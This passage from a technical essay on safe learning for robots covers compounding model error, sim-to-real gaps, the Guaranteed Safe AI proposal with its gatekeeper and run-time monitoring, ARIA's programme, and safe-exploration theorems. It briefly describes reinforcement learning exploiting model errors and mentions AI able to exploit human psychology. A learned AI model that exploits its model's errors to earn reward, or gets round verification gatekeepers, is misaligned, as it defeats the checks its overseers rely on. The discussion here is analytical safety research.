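Other people make the dynamics harder to model because they choose their own actions. Suppose half the cyclists at a junction swerve 2 metres to the left and half swerve 2 metres to the right. A model that minimises squared error and outputs a single position will predict the middle, where no cyclist goes. A model that outputs probabilities avoids this mistake, but it can still become inaccurate because people respond to the robot. When the robot's policy changes, pedestrians may give it more room or start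 stepping in front of it, in which case recordings made under the old policy no longer describe their behaviour.

A filter that treated every pedestrian as an adversary, as robust reachability treats a disturbance, would prevent a car from driving down an ordinary street at 10 m/s. A car that can brake at 8 m/s² takes 1.25 seconds to stop from that speed. In that time a pedestrian moving at 2 m/s covers 2.5 metres, so anyone on the pavement within that distance of the car's path could reach it before the car stopped.

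### Few data near failure

Data could in principle settle many of these questions, but Schoellig and colleagues note that purely data-driven models may need amounts that are expensive or infeasible to collect on real machines. Data are scarcest near failure, because collecting them can require letting failures happen, such as letting glasses slip to learn how slipping begins.

Ordinary operation yields little data about failures. If a robot completes 1,000 independent runs without dropping anything, the usual 95% upper confidence bound on its drop rate is about 3 in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million such runs under unchanged conditions. An effective safety filter also keeps the robot away from the boundary of the safe region, so its records lack the transitions that would show where that boundary is.

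A learned model still predicts what happens in the missing region by extrapolating from the rest. Omi and colleagues call the resulting problem model bias, in which an agent that plans with its own learned model "tends to agree with itself", especially early in learning, when it has few examples and no informative prior knowledge. The next section covers some formal answers to how much prior knowledge an agent needs before it can explore safely.

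### How small errors compound

A filter that looks ahead applies its model many times in a row. Let $f$ be the true transition rule and $\hat f$ the model, start both from the same state, and apply the same actions to each. Let $e_k$ be the distance between the predicted and the real state after $k$ steps. At each step, the model adds a fresh error of at most $\varepsilon$. It also starts from a slightly wrong state, and this stretches the existing gap by a factor of at most $L$, which measures how sensitive the model's output is to its starting state. So

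$$e_{k+1}\le L\,e_k+\varepsilon,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad e_T\le\varepsilon\,(1+L+\dots+L^{T-1})=\varepsilon\,\frac{L^T-1}{L-1}.$$

With $L=1.1$ and a one-step error $\varepsilon$ of 1 centimetre, the bound is about 16 centimetres after 10 steps and 11.6 metres after 50. Better one-step accuracy helps little. With $\varepsilon$ halved to 5 millimetres, the bound still reaches 11.6 metres after about 57 steps.

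Sensitivity matters more. At $L=1$ the formula reduces to $T\varepsilon$, which is 50 centimetres after 50 steps. At $L=0.9$ the bound never exceeds 10 centimetres, because each step shrinks the existing error by at least a tenth, which at 10 centimetres offsets the 1 centimetre the model can add. Contact can make $L$ very high for a single step. If one glass just clears the edge of a shelf and another, 2 millimetres lower, hits it, the two may be 20 centimetres apart a moment later, a hundred times their original separation.

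The bound is a worst case that assumes each error is as large as possible and points in the direction the system amplifies most. If the errors were independent and random, with a typical size of 1 centimetre and $L=1$, the typical gap after 50 steps would be about 7 centimetres, because random errors partly cancel. Errors from a wrong friction coefficient cancel less, because they tend to push every prediction the same way.

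Replanning also helps, because a filter that measures the state at every step starts each prediction from the measured state, so the robot does not drift 11.6 metres from its plan. But before the filter accepts an action, it has to establish that a safe continuation exists, and that check relies on the whole prediction. Wang and colleagues list shorter predictions as a possible mitigation. In a safety filter, shorter predictions accumulate less error but also give less warning. A horizon shorter than the time needed to stop can miss a collision altogether, unless the plan has to end in a state known to be safe.

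### Optimising against a wrong model

So far the actions have been fixed in advance. In practice, an algorithm chooses them by comparing their predicted outcomes, and this selection introduces a bias even when the model's predictions are unbiased.

Searching over more plans makes the model's prediction for the chosen plan less trustworthy. Suppose a planner compares 100 plans for carrying a glass past a cupboard, all of which would actually leave zero clearance. The model's errors in predicted clearance are independent across plans and normally distributed, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. If the planner picks the plan with the largest predicted clearance, that prediction will on average be about 2.5 centimetres, all of it error. With 10,000 plans, the average rises to almost 4 centimetres.

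Reinforcement learning searches thoroughly for behavior that earns reward, including behavior that works only because the model is wrong. If the model lets a glass pass through a cupboard door, and doing so saves time, training in that model will tend to find this error and reward the policy for exploiting it. Wang and colleagues distinguish planning with a model while the robot runs from learning in imagined experience beforehand. In the second case, the finished policy may run without the model but can keep the biases it learned in training, and correcting the model later does not remove them.

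A model's overestimates of danger get less attention than its underestimates. When a model wrongly predicts disaster in some region, the agent avoids that region, loses some reward, and collects no data that would correct the mistake.

The usual test of a model is its average prediction error on recorded data, which can hide rare, large errors. Suppose a model is off by 1 millimetre in 99.9% of recorded transitions and by 1 metre in the remaining 0.1%, all at the edge of the table. Its average error is about 2 millimetres, which looks excellent. The policy that collected the data rarely visited the places where the error is 1 metre, but an optimiser may send the robot mainly there.

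Wang and colleagues propose a different test, which they call decision-critical error. For a given state and set of candidate plans, a model implies certain facts relevant to safety, such as which plans are feasible, which is safest and how small the margin gets. Write these as $G(M,z,\mathcal A)$, for a model $M$, an internal state $z$ and a set of plans $\mathcal A$. Comparing a reference model $M$ with another model $M'$ gives

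$$\mathrm{DCE}(M,M')=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } G(M,z,\mathcal A)\ne G(M',z,\mathcal A),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A 5-centimetre error in the middle of a table may change none of these facts, while a 5-millimetre error at the edge may reverse the ranking of two plans. Wang and colleagues stress that the test does not give a universal safety score, because the result depends on the planner, the horizon and the plans being compared. The test also needs a reference model, and nobody has a trustworthy one near failure. Still, the test rightly focuses on the consequences of prediction errors. The survey by Wang and colleagues, which cites 163 works, lists as a main limitation that few studies trace the whole chain from a prediction to its consequence.

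### Simulators and the gap to reality

Many teams train a policy in a simulator and then transfer it to a real machine. A simulator is a dynamics model, so the difficulties above apply to it too. According to Wang and colleagues, a physics simulator can come with explicit conditions under which its equations hold, whereas a learned simulator depends on its training data and on how well it generalises beyond them.

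Zhou and colleagues accept that transfer reduces the amount of learning on the real machine, and with it the risk of trying a dangerous intermediate policy. They add that it provides no reliable safety guarantee, because the method takes no account of the mismatch between simulation and reality. In their own approach, the real system follows

$$\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u+d(x),$$

where $f$ and $g$ come from the simulator and $d$ is whatever the simulator leaves out. Feedback from the real system then corrects the initial estimate of the safe region. But $d$ depends only on the current state. A motor that responds late would not fit this form without extra state variables, since its output depends on earlier commands.

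Late response caused the truck filter that Alan and colleagues tested to fail. An acceleration error of 4 m/s², about the largest they measured, would put the truck 2 metres from its predicted position within one second and make its speed wrong by 4 m/s.

Designers learn more from measurements of this kind on a full-size machine than from a simulated substitute. Shih and colleagues, for example, imitated the gap between model and machine by perturbing the physical parameters of a simulated robot and adding noise that their model did not contain. This is a sensible and inexpensive first test, but it covers only the kinds of mismatch that the experimenters thought to add, and the truck's delay was a kind that its designers had left out.

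A digital twin is a simulation of one particular machine that is updated from the machine's sensors, so it can track some of the drift in friction or payload. Wang and colleagues point out that keeping the twin synchronised with the machine then becomes a safety requirement itself.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper whose authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes giving AI systems in general quantitative safety guarantees. This requires three components. A world model, which serves as the dynamics model, describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can audit, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. "World model" here includes models that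 people write by hand.

The first two components are a dynamics model and a risk function under other names, and the verifier does the job of a robot's safety filter at a much larger scale. The world model also has to handle both Bayesian uncertainty, which comes with probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, where the modeller can give a range for a value but has no basis for saying how likely each value in that range is.

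Critics object first that a proof applies to symbols and not to the world. For instance, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to check a design for the Perseverance Mars lander against every legal input. The check covered errors in the design but not the physics of the landing or a defective transistor in the computer.

A related objection is that the proposal's hardest applications require scientific knowledge that does not exist. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares the knowledge needed to prove that biological designs are harmless to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He says that much human RNA has no known function and that the model would also need quantum chemistry. He adds that limiting AI to formally verified tools would not be competitive with building generally capable systems.

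Nora Ammann, one of the 17 authors, agrees in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the guarantees are about a model and that no model is perfect, but she argues that the model needs to be accurate but doesn't have to be exact. A model that predicts a temperature below 50 degrees is correct whether the real value is 20 or 45. The approach needs a sound overapproximation, which is a model whose range of permitted outcomes always contains the real one. If every outcome in the range is acceptable, so is the real outcome. The same reasoning applies to the car filter that allowed for any braking limit between 5 and 8 m/s².

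The reply is logically correct, but it doesn't show that a sound model can be informative enough to use. A model that allows anything to happen is sound, but no action is provably safe under it. The compounding bound is also a sound overapproximation where its assumptions hold, but after 50 steps it only guarantees that the robot's hand is within 11.6 metres of the prediction, which rules out almost nothing in a kitchen. Hatfield-Dodds raised this problem in response to Ammann, calling it "risible" to claim that informative sound overapproximations are feasible, or that anyone will be able to specify and verify non-trivial safety properties. Another commenter asked what a sound overapproximation of human psychology would look like, given that the proposal is meant to cover AI systems able to exploit it. For human psychology, the objection looks decisive until someone produces even a partial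 example.

Defenders have narrowed the claim. Agustin Martinez Suñe points out that the approach does not require a zero failure rate, because the specification can set a limit on the probability of harm. That target is more reasonable, but the probability still comes from the model. Steve Omohundro, another of the 17 authors, concedes that verifying the inner workings of today's large neural networks is unlikely to be practical. He proposes a gatekeeper. The AI system may run any computation, but it must submit each solution with a proof that the solution meets the specification, and a simple program checks the proof before the solution is used.

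Omohundro also argues that engineers can design systems to need less modelling. For example, a gatekeeper on a DNA synthesis machine would not have to predict which sequences are harmful if it allowed only those on a list approved by a biosafety board. This avoids the thousand years of microbiology, but the board would still have to make the biological judgements, and the gatekeeper would block every new sequence until the board had considered it. Guarding the machine against physical tampering would still require a model of the machine.

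Ammann's summary of the proposal adds run-time monitoring, which compares observations with the world model and switches to a trusted backup if they disagree. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea but says it would be pointless if anyone really believed in the guarantee. This objection is weaker than his others, because the guarantee depends on the model being right, and the monitor tests whether it is. The main difficulty is that the first clear disagreement may come too late to brake.

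### What ARIA's programme has done since

Hatfield-Dodds also called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. A defender replied that less than a year had passed since the position paper, and that projects funded by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body, should serve as tests. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 with Dalrymple as its director, and has a budget of £59 million.

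Some of the first ARIA-funded applications faced the modelling problem directly. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams received funding to work on quantitative guarantees in areas such as infrastructure, healthcare and manufacturing. One Oxford project, SAGEflex, concerns a British power grid in which learning agents would coordinate millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries. Its team plans to write rigorous safety specifications and a graded set of test problems, because the lack of guarantees has kept grid operators from adopting such agents.

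ARIA then stopped selecting a dedicated team to develop the necessary machine-learning capabilities, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, so such a team now seemed much less valuable. The revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), is by Ammann, who had succeeded him as director. She reports that the £18 million set aside for the team's work went to mathematical tools for modelling and verification. She also writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper system has become less likely.

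ARIA also dropped a planned second funding call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes. Existing projects continue to their scheduled end, and a few may be extended. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, describes cybersecurity as the new priority. In a call open until 1 July 2026, ARIA sought teams to build and verify security-critical components or to attack them.

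Software is a good place to start because a program's text and the processor's rules together give a nearly exact transition rule. No one has such a rule for a towel or a pedestrian. Ammann cites an earlier American programme, HACMS, in which verified components, including an operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks on real systems, among them a crewed helicopter. The proofs established properties of the helicopter's software, not of its flight. She notes that the effort of writing such proofs has grown steeply with the size of the system, and the current programme depends on AI now being able to do much of that work.

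ARIA attributes the change to the pace of AI progress, not to any failure to model the physical world. But success in cybersecurity would leave the main objection largely untested. The toolkit is still meant to express models that combine continuous motion, chance and Knightian uncertainty, and Ammann lists energy, transport and medical devices as areas to enter as the tools mature. She suggests that verification of scientific models with uncertain causes, such as those of epidemics or the climate, may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. The programme ends in late 2027.

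## How much must be known before exploration can be safe?

If nobody can supply an accurate model, the agent has to gather data itself, and it must choose its first action before it has any. Suppose a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen faces two unlabelled switches. One turns on the light, and the other starts a waste-disposal unit while someone's hand is inside. If the robot can't observe which is which, neither switch is guaranteed to be safe to press first.

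Randomising does not help. If the robot presses switch 1 with probability $p$, it injures someone with probability $p$ in one world and $1-p$ in the other, so the risk is at least a half in one of them. A better learning algorithm doesn't help either, because it has no data until the robot presses a switch. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) likewise states that a constrained reinforcement learning agent that starts with no information cannot ensure zero violations with high probability.

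The argument no longer holds once the robot has some relevant knowledge. If it has good reason to think the first world is 99.9% likely, pressing switch 2 carries a risk of 0.1%. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) represents such knowledge as a prior belief over possible environments, which its algorithm takes as input along with a required safety level. Enforcing that level exactly is NP-hard, which in practice means intractable for large problems. The algorithm therefore replaces the many possible environments with a single averaged one and corrects the rewards so that it never overestimates safety. The result may be overcautious. It is provably safe under the prior belief, but the guarantee may not hold if that belief is wrong.

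The robot could also leave both switches alone. That may be safe in both worlds, but it reveals nothing about the wiring.

When actions have lasting effects, an action is safe only if it leaves a safe way to continue. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) therefore requires every policy tried during learning to satisfy the constraints indefinitely, and does not allow stopping a run just before a violation.

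### An unknown linear system

Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, study one of the simplest control problems with a continuous state. A system has one position $x$ and one action $u$, and moves according to

$$x_{t+1}=a x_t+b u_t+w_t,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are unknown constants and $w_t$ is a random disturbance. The agent pays a cost for being far from zero and for using large actions. Safety means that the expected next position, $ax_t+bu_t$, stays between two limits.

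Suppose the limits are −2 and 2, the position is 1, and the agent knows that $a=3$ but only that $b$ is either 1 or −1. If it does nothing, the expected next position is 3, which is outside the limits. The safe actions lie between −5 and −1 if $b=1$, and between 1 and 5 if $b=-1$. No action is in both ranges, so without knowing the sign of $b$, the agent has no action it knows to be safe, as in the kitchen problem.

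Schiffer and Janson state that without prior knowledge, no first action is guaranteed to be safe for every $a$ and $b$. However, their system starts at exactly zero, where doing nothing is safe for one step whatever $a$ and $b$ are, so the problem arises only after the first disturbance moves the system off zero.

They therefore assume that the designer knows a range for each constant. They also assume that the designer has an initial controller that, starting from any position the disturbances are likely to produce, keeps the expected position slightly inside the limits. The required margin shrinks toward zero as the run gets longer, so the second assumption amounts to knowing some safe controller.

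Under these assumptions, and some smoothness conditions on the costs, their algorithms stay safe for the whole run with a probability that approaches 1 as the run gets longer. They measure performance by regret, the total extra cost compared with the best safe controller that could be picked from a reference class with full knowledge of the dynamics. Regret grows in proportion to $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ steps, or to $\sqrt T$ if the disturbances are sometimes large enough to carry the system across the whole safe region. Over a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, regret is 10,000 in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

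Larger disturbances help because they force the controller to make corrections near the limits. If the controller always applies $u=-Kx$, the data depend only on $a-bK$, so the agent cannot separate $a$ from $b$. Corrections near the limits are not proportional to $x$ in this way, so the agent can learn both constants without deliberate experiments.

These results cover only one dimension. Schiffer and Janson write that, to their knowledge, nobody has quantified exactly how much prior information safe learning needs. Their own assumptions are sufficient for safe learning and, by their description, only slightly stronger than requiring that some safe adaptive controller exists.

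### When the safe set cannot grow

An initial safe action is not enough if the agent cannot learn from it. Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, study this problem where actions have no lasting effects. In each round the agent chooses an action $a$, learns the loss every action would have brought, and receives a noisy measurement of an unknown constraint function $f^\star(a)$, which must not exceed zero. The agent knows only that $f^\star$ belongs to some family of functions.

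The algorithm keeps two sets of actions. The pessimistic set contains actions that are safe under every function in the family that still fits the data, and the optimistic set contains those that are safe under at least one such function. The best action could be anywhere in the optimistic set, but the learner is allowed to play only actions from the pessimistic set.

Now suppose that the learner has a set $P^\star$ of safe actions and knows the constraint exactly at every one of them. Suppose also that for each action outside $P^\star$, some function in the family fits everything the learner knows and makes that action unsafe. If every action in $P^\star$ loses at least $c^\star$ more than the best safe action, then any learner that guarantees safety has

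$$\text{Regret}_T\ \ge\ T\,c^\star.$$

With $c^\star=0.2$, the learner loses at least 200 over 1,000 rounds and 200,000 over a million. Its average performance never catches up because it can never leave $P^\star$. Any action outside $P^\star$ would be unsafe in some world that fits all the evidence.

Sridharan and Yoo give an example in which the constraint is $f\cdot a\le 0$ for an unknown vector $f$, and the only action known to be safe is $a=0$. Since $f\cdot 0=0$ for every $f$, each measurement contains only noise and reveals nothing about $f$, so the learner plays zero forever.

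Learning becomes possible if the example's constraint is changed slightly to $f\cdot a\le b$, where $b$ is positive and known, and every action of length up to $b$ is safe. The algorithm can then choose an action from the optimistic set and shrink it towards zero until it lies in the pessimistic set. The shortened action points in the same direction, so measuring it still gives information about that direction. When losses are linear, regret then grows only as $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, and halving $b$ doubles the regret bound.

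The impossibility result also applies to reinforcement learning, which includes problems with one state and one step per episode. The $\sqrt T$ guarantee does not carry over, and Sridharan and Yoo leave that extension to future work. They also show that most of the difficulty disappears if the total violation only has to grow more slowly than $T$, in which case the learner can choose actions directly from the optimistic set. This weaker requirement may be acceptable for a limit on energy use, but is unlikely to be acceptable for a limit on injuries.

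### Known and unknown safe policies

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proves how knowing a safe policy helps when actions have lasting effects. The setting is $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, with finitely many states and actions and unknown transition probabilities, rewards and costs. The expected total cost of an episode must not exceed a budget $d$. Earlier algorithms achieved reward regret of order $\sqrt K$, but their total constraint violation could also grow as $\sqrt K$.

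In the first theorem, the agent knows a strictly safe policy, meaning one whose expected cost $c_0$ is below the budget, and it knows $c_0$. (An extension relaxes the need to know $c_0$.) The algorithm repeats this policy until it can estimate its cost well enough. From then on it considers every policy whose pessimistically estimated cost fits the budget, and runs the one with the highest optimistically estimated reward. The pessimistic estimate adds a surcharge to each action in each state, which shrinks as the agent tries that action more often, so unfamiliar actions look expensive. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for a $\delta$ the designer chooses, every policy the agent runs stays within the budget. The main term of the regret is of order

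$$\frac{H^3}{d-c_0}\sqrt{|S|^3|A|K},$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions.

The slack $d-c_0$ allows the agent to explore. Suppose the budget is 1 knock per episode, the safe policy averages 0.5, and the worst possible policy causes 10. An agent runs an untested policy in one episode out of 20, chosen at random, and the safe policy otherwise. Even if the untested policy is the worst possible, the expected number of knocks per episode is $0.95\times0.5+0.05\times10=0.975$, which is within the budget. The algorithm's regret proof uses a similar mixture of the safe policy and the best one, although the algorithm itself does not explore in exactly this way.

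*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) finds that zero-violation results based on a safe fallback generally rely on known slack and a limit on how bad any single step can be. If the worst policy in the example had a cost of 1,000 instead of 10, the agent could try it in only about one episode in 2,000.

"Zero violation" here therefore refers to the expected cost, not to individual episodes. Because costs are never negative, no policy can have an expected cost below zero, so the theorem also excludes a budget of zero and cannot guarantee that the robot never breaks a glass.

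The bound is also very loose. With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps per episode and a slack of 0.5, it is about $126{,}000\sqrt K$, even without its constants, logarithms and a further fixed term. The largest possible regret over $K$ episodes is $10K$, so the bound is uninformative until about 160 million episodes. Actual performance may be much better, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

The second theorem covers an agent that knows a strictly safe policy exists and knows its cost, but does not know which policy it is. This agent cannot always avoid violations, by the two-world argument. Liu and colleagues' second algorithm starts with a stricter budget than the real one and gradually relaxes it, and raises a penalty weight whenever estimated costs are too high. Reward regret is again of order $\sqrt K$, and with high probability the total violation stays below a constant that does not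 depend on $K$.

That constant can be large, on the order of a billion in the ten-state example with the same factors left out. The total is also a net sum, so an episode below the budget offsets one above it. If an agent exceeds the budget by 2 in each of 100 episodes and then stays 0.5 below it for 400 episodes, its recorded violation is zero. The violations come in the early episodes, when a real machine would be least able to tolerate them.

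A known safe policy is therefore valuable, and many practical algorithms start from one. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), for example, the agent switches to such a policy when it is uncertain enough about its model that an action might be unsafe.

### Extending a safe set with a smoothness bound

To try anything other than its safe policy, an agent needs some reason to think that similar behaviour has similar consequences. A Lipschitz constant $L$ makes this precise: it is a limit on how much a function can change per unit of change in its input. Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2023), in *A computationally lightweight safe learning algorithm*, use one to tune the settings of a robot's controller. Each experiment is a complete run with one setting $a$, and it returns a noisy measurement of a safety margin $g(a)$, such as the robot's distance from an obstacle. A new setting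 $a'$ counts as safe if

$$l(a)-L\,\|a-a'\|\ \ge\ 0$$

for some setting $a$ already in the safe set, where $l(a)$ is a lower confidence bound on the margin at $a$.

Suppose the margin at the starting setting is 0.6, known without error, and $L=2$. The margin can fall by at most 2 per unit of change, so every setting within 0.3 is safe. The robot tries a setting 0.3 away and measures a margin of 0.5, which extends the safe set by another 0.25 in that direction. If the margin had fallen as fast as $L$ allows, it would be zero there and expansion would stop. Noise slows expansion because if the robot knows only that the first margin is at least 0.5, it can move at most 0.25 on the first step.

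If the true constant is 4, a step of 0.3 can reduce the margin by 1.2, from 0.6 to −0.6, which would make the robot hit the obstacle. A designer who assumes a constant of 20 to be cautious gets a radius of only 0.03.

Baumann and colleagues assume a known Lipschitz constant and a known set of safe initial settings, and they prove safety for a finite set of candidates. The initial settings must be safe but may perform terribly, for example by barely moving a robot arm. In their test with a simulated seven-joint arm, a controller based on an approximate model provided a safe starting point. Their algorithm explored the safe region about as well as SafeOpt, an established method of this type, with much less computation.

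They note that the constant can be approximated from data. However, measurements give only a lower bound on it, because the function can change more sharply where the robot has not measured. For any two settings, the constant is at least the difference in margin divided by the distance between them. Suppose the robot tests settings 0.1 apart and measures a margin of 0.6 every time. If the true constant were 20, the margin could still fall to −0.4 halfway between two tested settings and recover before the next one. Testing at closer intervals narrows these gaps but does not remove them, and settings outside the safe set remain untested. An upper bound has to come from another source, such as the physics of the machine, and contact makes it hard to find.

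In Sridharan and Yoo's linear example, an initial safe set and a smoothness bound each imply the other. If every action $a$ of length up to $b$ satisfies $f\cdot a\le b$, then $f$ has length at most 1, which gives a Lipschitz constant of 1. Conversely, action zero has a margin of $b$, so a Lipschitz constant of 1 certifies every action within distance $b$ of it as safe. In their other example, action zero has no margin, so even a correct constant certifies no other action as safe.

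### Safe regions separated by unsafe ones

Suppose a robot arm works safely with a controller setting between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3, but hits an obstacle at settings between 1 and 2. The arm starts at 0.5 and can extend its safe set towards 1. Its steps approach zero as the safety margin does, so it never certifies a setting above 1. Exploring this way, it cannot find the settings between 2 and 3, which may be much better.

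The obstacle is a lack of information. An engineer can change the setting from 0.9 to 2.1 without running the arm at 1.5, but can't infer from measurements near 0.9 that 2.1 is safe.

Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this limit in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, which considers an agent that learns unknown nonlinear dynamics. The agent may run only policies that are safe under every dynamics model still consistent with its data. This set of policies grows as the agent learns, but disconnected safe policies stay out of reach because finding them would require running policies that might be unsafe. The theorems therefore guarantee that the agent will find, up to a chosen tolerance, the safe policies connected to those it started with. The final policy is called close to optimal relative to the best policy in this connected set.

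Even this guarantee requires substantial prior knowledge. The dynamics must be Lipschitz continuous, a related measure of how sharply they can vary must have a known bound, and disturbances must be bounded. The agent must also start in a known safe set where it can remain indefinitely, and be able to move between any two states in that set within a fixed time, under every plausible model.

With stronger assumptions about the whole function, measurements in one region could show whether another is safe. If an engineer knew that the arm's margin followed a particular formula with two unknown constants, precise measurements between 0 and 1 might determine the margin everywhere. A simulator or a second safe starting point could also help, but in each case someone must supply the additional knowledge.

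### Zero violation with unknown drift

*Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control* (Ray, Nakahira and Kar, 2024) presents a method that appears to avoid most of these limits. It needs neither a safe starting policy nor a full model, and it guarantees zero violations after observing the system for an arbitrarily short time. The system follows $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$, where the drift $f$ is how the state would change with no action. The drift is known only to be continuous and bounded on bounded regions.

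Ray and colleagues first prove that a single observation is not enough, even if $g$ is known. Suppose a room must stay above 15 degrees. One thermometer reading of 15 does not show whether the temperature is falling by 3 degrees per hour or by 300, so no heater setting is certain to keep the room warm enough.

A short history shows the current rate of change, which already includes the drift. Suppose the temperature is falling at 3 degrees per hour, and each extra unit of heating raises the rate by between 1 and 4 degrees per hour. Adding 3.5 units changes the rate to between +0.5 and +11 degrees per hour, so the room warms in every case. This holds whether the cause is an open window or a cold night. In general, the method subtracts the effect of the previous action and adds the effect of the new one, and the unknown drift cancels out.

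If the unit might cool the room instead of heating it, the two-world argument applies again. The method therefore assumes that the designer knows which way actions push the state, and upper and lower bounds on how strongly they push it. Ray and colleagues argue that the designer can often infer this from the structure of the machine. For example, turning a bicycle's handlebars left makes it go left. The designer must also supply the barrier function.

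The most restrictive assumption is that actions can directly push the state in every direction. This excludes any machine whose motors apply forces and whose state includes both positions and speeds. The braking car is one example, because it can change its speed at once but its distance only later.

The theorem also places no limit on the size of an action. If a controller can immediately push the state in any direction as hard as necessary, it can turn back at the edge of the failure set, so the unsafe set is no larger than the failure set. The assumptions therefore remove the main difficulty of safe control. Ray and colleagues suggest a wider safety margin when actions are limited, but choosing one that is wide enough requires knowing how strong the drift can be.

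In simulation, the method kept a one-dimensional system safe from the start, before competing algorithms had collected enough data to do so. It also trained a policy for a four-dimensional vehicle model without violations, whereas two standard learning algorithms violated the constraint. The paper leaves noise and discrete time steps for future work. Noise could be a serious problem, because an error of 0.1 degrees between two thermometer readings one second apart looks like a change of 360 degrees per hour.

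## Can the dynamics be learned without accidents?

Few machines can push their state directly in every direction, so most agents need a dynamics model and have to learn it over many trials. Methods that try to learn one without accidents follow the same loop. The designer supplies recorded data or a policy already known to be safe. The agent fits a dynamics model that gives an error bar for each prediction, and it acts only where the error bars are small and the predicted outcomes are safe. It then refits the model with the new data added, and the region where it may act usually grows.

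Suppose a robot has carried a full glass of water at up to 0.5 metres per second without spilling. A model fitted to those runs may still be accurate at 0.55, so the robot tries 0.55, and the new runs support predictions at 0.6. By repeating these steps, the robot can get close to the speed at which water spills without reaching it. But if water starts to spill abruptly at 0.58 and the model's error bars at 0.6 are too narrow, the robot will try 0.6 and spill.

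The error bars should measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data and shrinks with more. An uneven floor also makes the water's motion uncertain, but more data can't remove that uncertainty. A method that confused the two might keep the robot off a bumpy floor that it had already crossed many times.

### Gaussian processes and ensembles

Early versions of the loop used Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process assumes that similar inputs have similar outputs, and a length scale sets how close the inputs have to be. In the most common version, one exact measurement shrinks the error bar to about 10% of its original width at a distance of 0.1 length scales, to about 80% at a distance of 1, and hardly at all at a distance of 3. Someone has to choose the length scale or estimate it from data, and if it is too long, the error bars are too narrow.

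According to *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, a 2017 method by Felix Berkenkamp and co-workers guaranteed both safety and optimality, but it required dividing the state space into cells and resetting the system at every time step. Gaussian processes are also slow, because the time for an exact fit grows with the cube of the number of data points, so ten times as much data takes a thousand times as long.

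Most recent methods instead use an ensemble, a set of neural networks trained on the same data. The networks differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. Their predictions are similar where data are plentiful but can differ where data are scarce, so disagreement between the predictions serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Each network usually outputs a probability distribution, whose width represents random effects such as the bumpy floor.

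No theorem guarantees that the networks disagree wherever they are wrong. If an ensemble has learned braking on dry roads and has no input for wetness, its members will agree on a stopping distance that is too short in the rain.

### Penalising imagined failures

A learned model allows the agent to make mistakes in simulation. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022), the engineer specifies the failure set and the agent simulates short runs with an ensemble of learned models. A simulated run that reaches failure stays there and receives a reward of $-C$ at every later step. If $C$ is too small, the agent may prefer a run that earns a high reward before failing.

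To work out how large $C$ must be, Thomas and colleagues assume that once failure has become unavoidable, it happens within $H^*$ steps whatever the agent does. An unsafe action can then earn at most the largest reward $r_{\max}$ for $H^*$ steps, followed by $-C$ forever. A safe action allows the agent to earn at least the smallest reward $r_{\min}$ forever. With both discounted totals multiplied by $1-\gamma$, the safe action is always worth more if

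$$(1-\gamma^{H^*})\,r_{\max}-\gamma^{H^*}C<r_{\min},\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad C>\gamma^{-H^*}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})-r_{\max}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, $C$ must be about 0.11 when $H^*$ is 10 steps, 1.7 when it is 100, and 151 when it is 500. The required $C$ grows with $H^*$ because discounting makes a distant failure count for less.

Choosing $H^*$ requires some knowledge of the dynamics. If a car needs 2.5 seconds to brake from 20 metres per second, a crash can become unavoidable up to 2.5 seconds before the car hits the wall, which is 25 steps at ten steps per second. Thomas and colleagues tried horizons of 5 and 10 steps in their tasks and used 10. A longer horizon makes the assumption more likely to hold but gives prediction errors more steps to compound.

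Their main theorem extends the argument to a learned model. The model outputs a set of possible next states, and the theorem assumes it is calibrated, meaning that the set always contains the true next state. The agent values each action by the worst next state in the set. If the highest of these pessimistic estimates is at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, the action with that estimate is safe. Far from the data, the sets may be so large that no estimate reaches this threshold, and the theorem then doesn't guarantee safety.

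The tested method departs from the theorem by averaging over the ensemble's predictions instead of taking the worst case, which was too cautious and seemed to harm exploration. Even the worst case would have covered only the few states the networks predicted, and in a continuous state space the true next state almost never matches one of them exactly.

In four simulated locomotion tasks, the method earned at least as much reward as model-free safe-learning algorithms, with a fraction of the violations. The agent collects its first data with a random policy, which would soon make a hopping robot fall over, so the method was not meant to prevent all violations from the first step.

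### Learning barrier certificates

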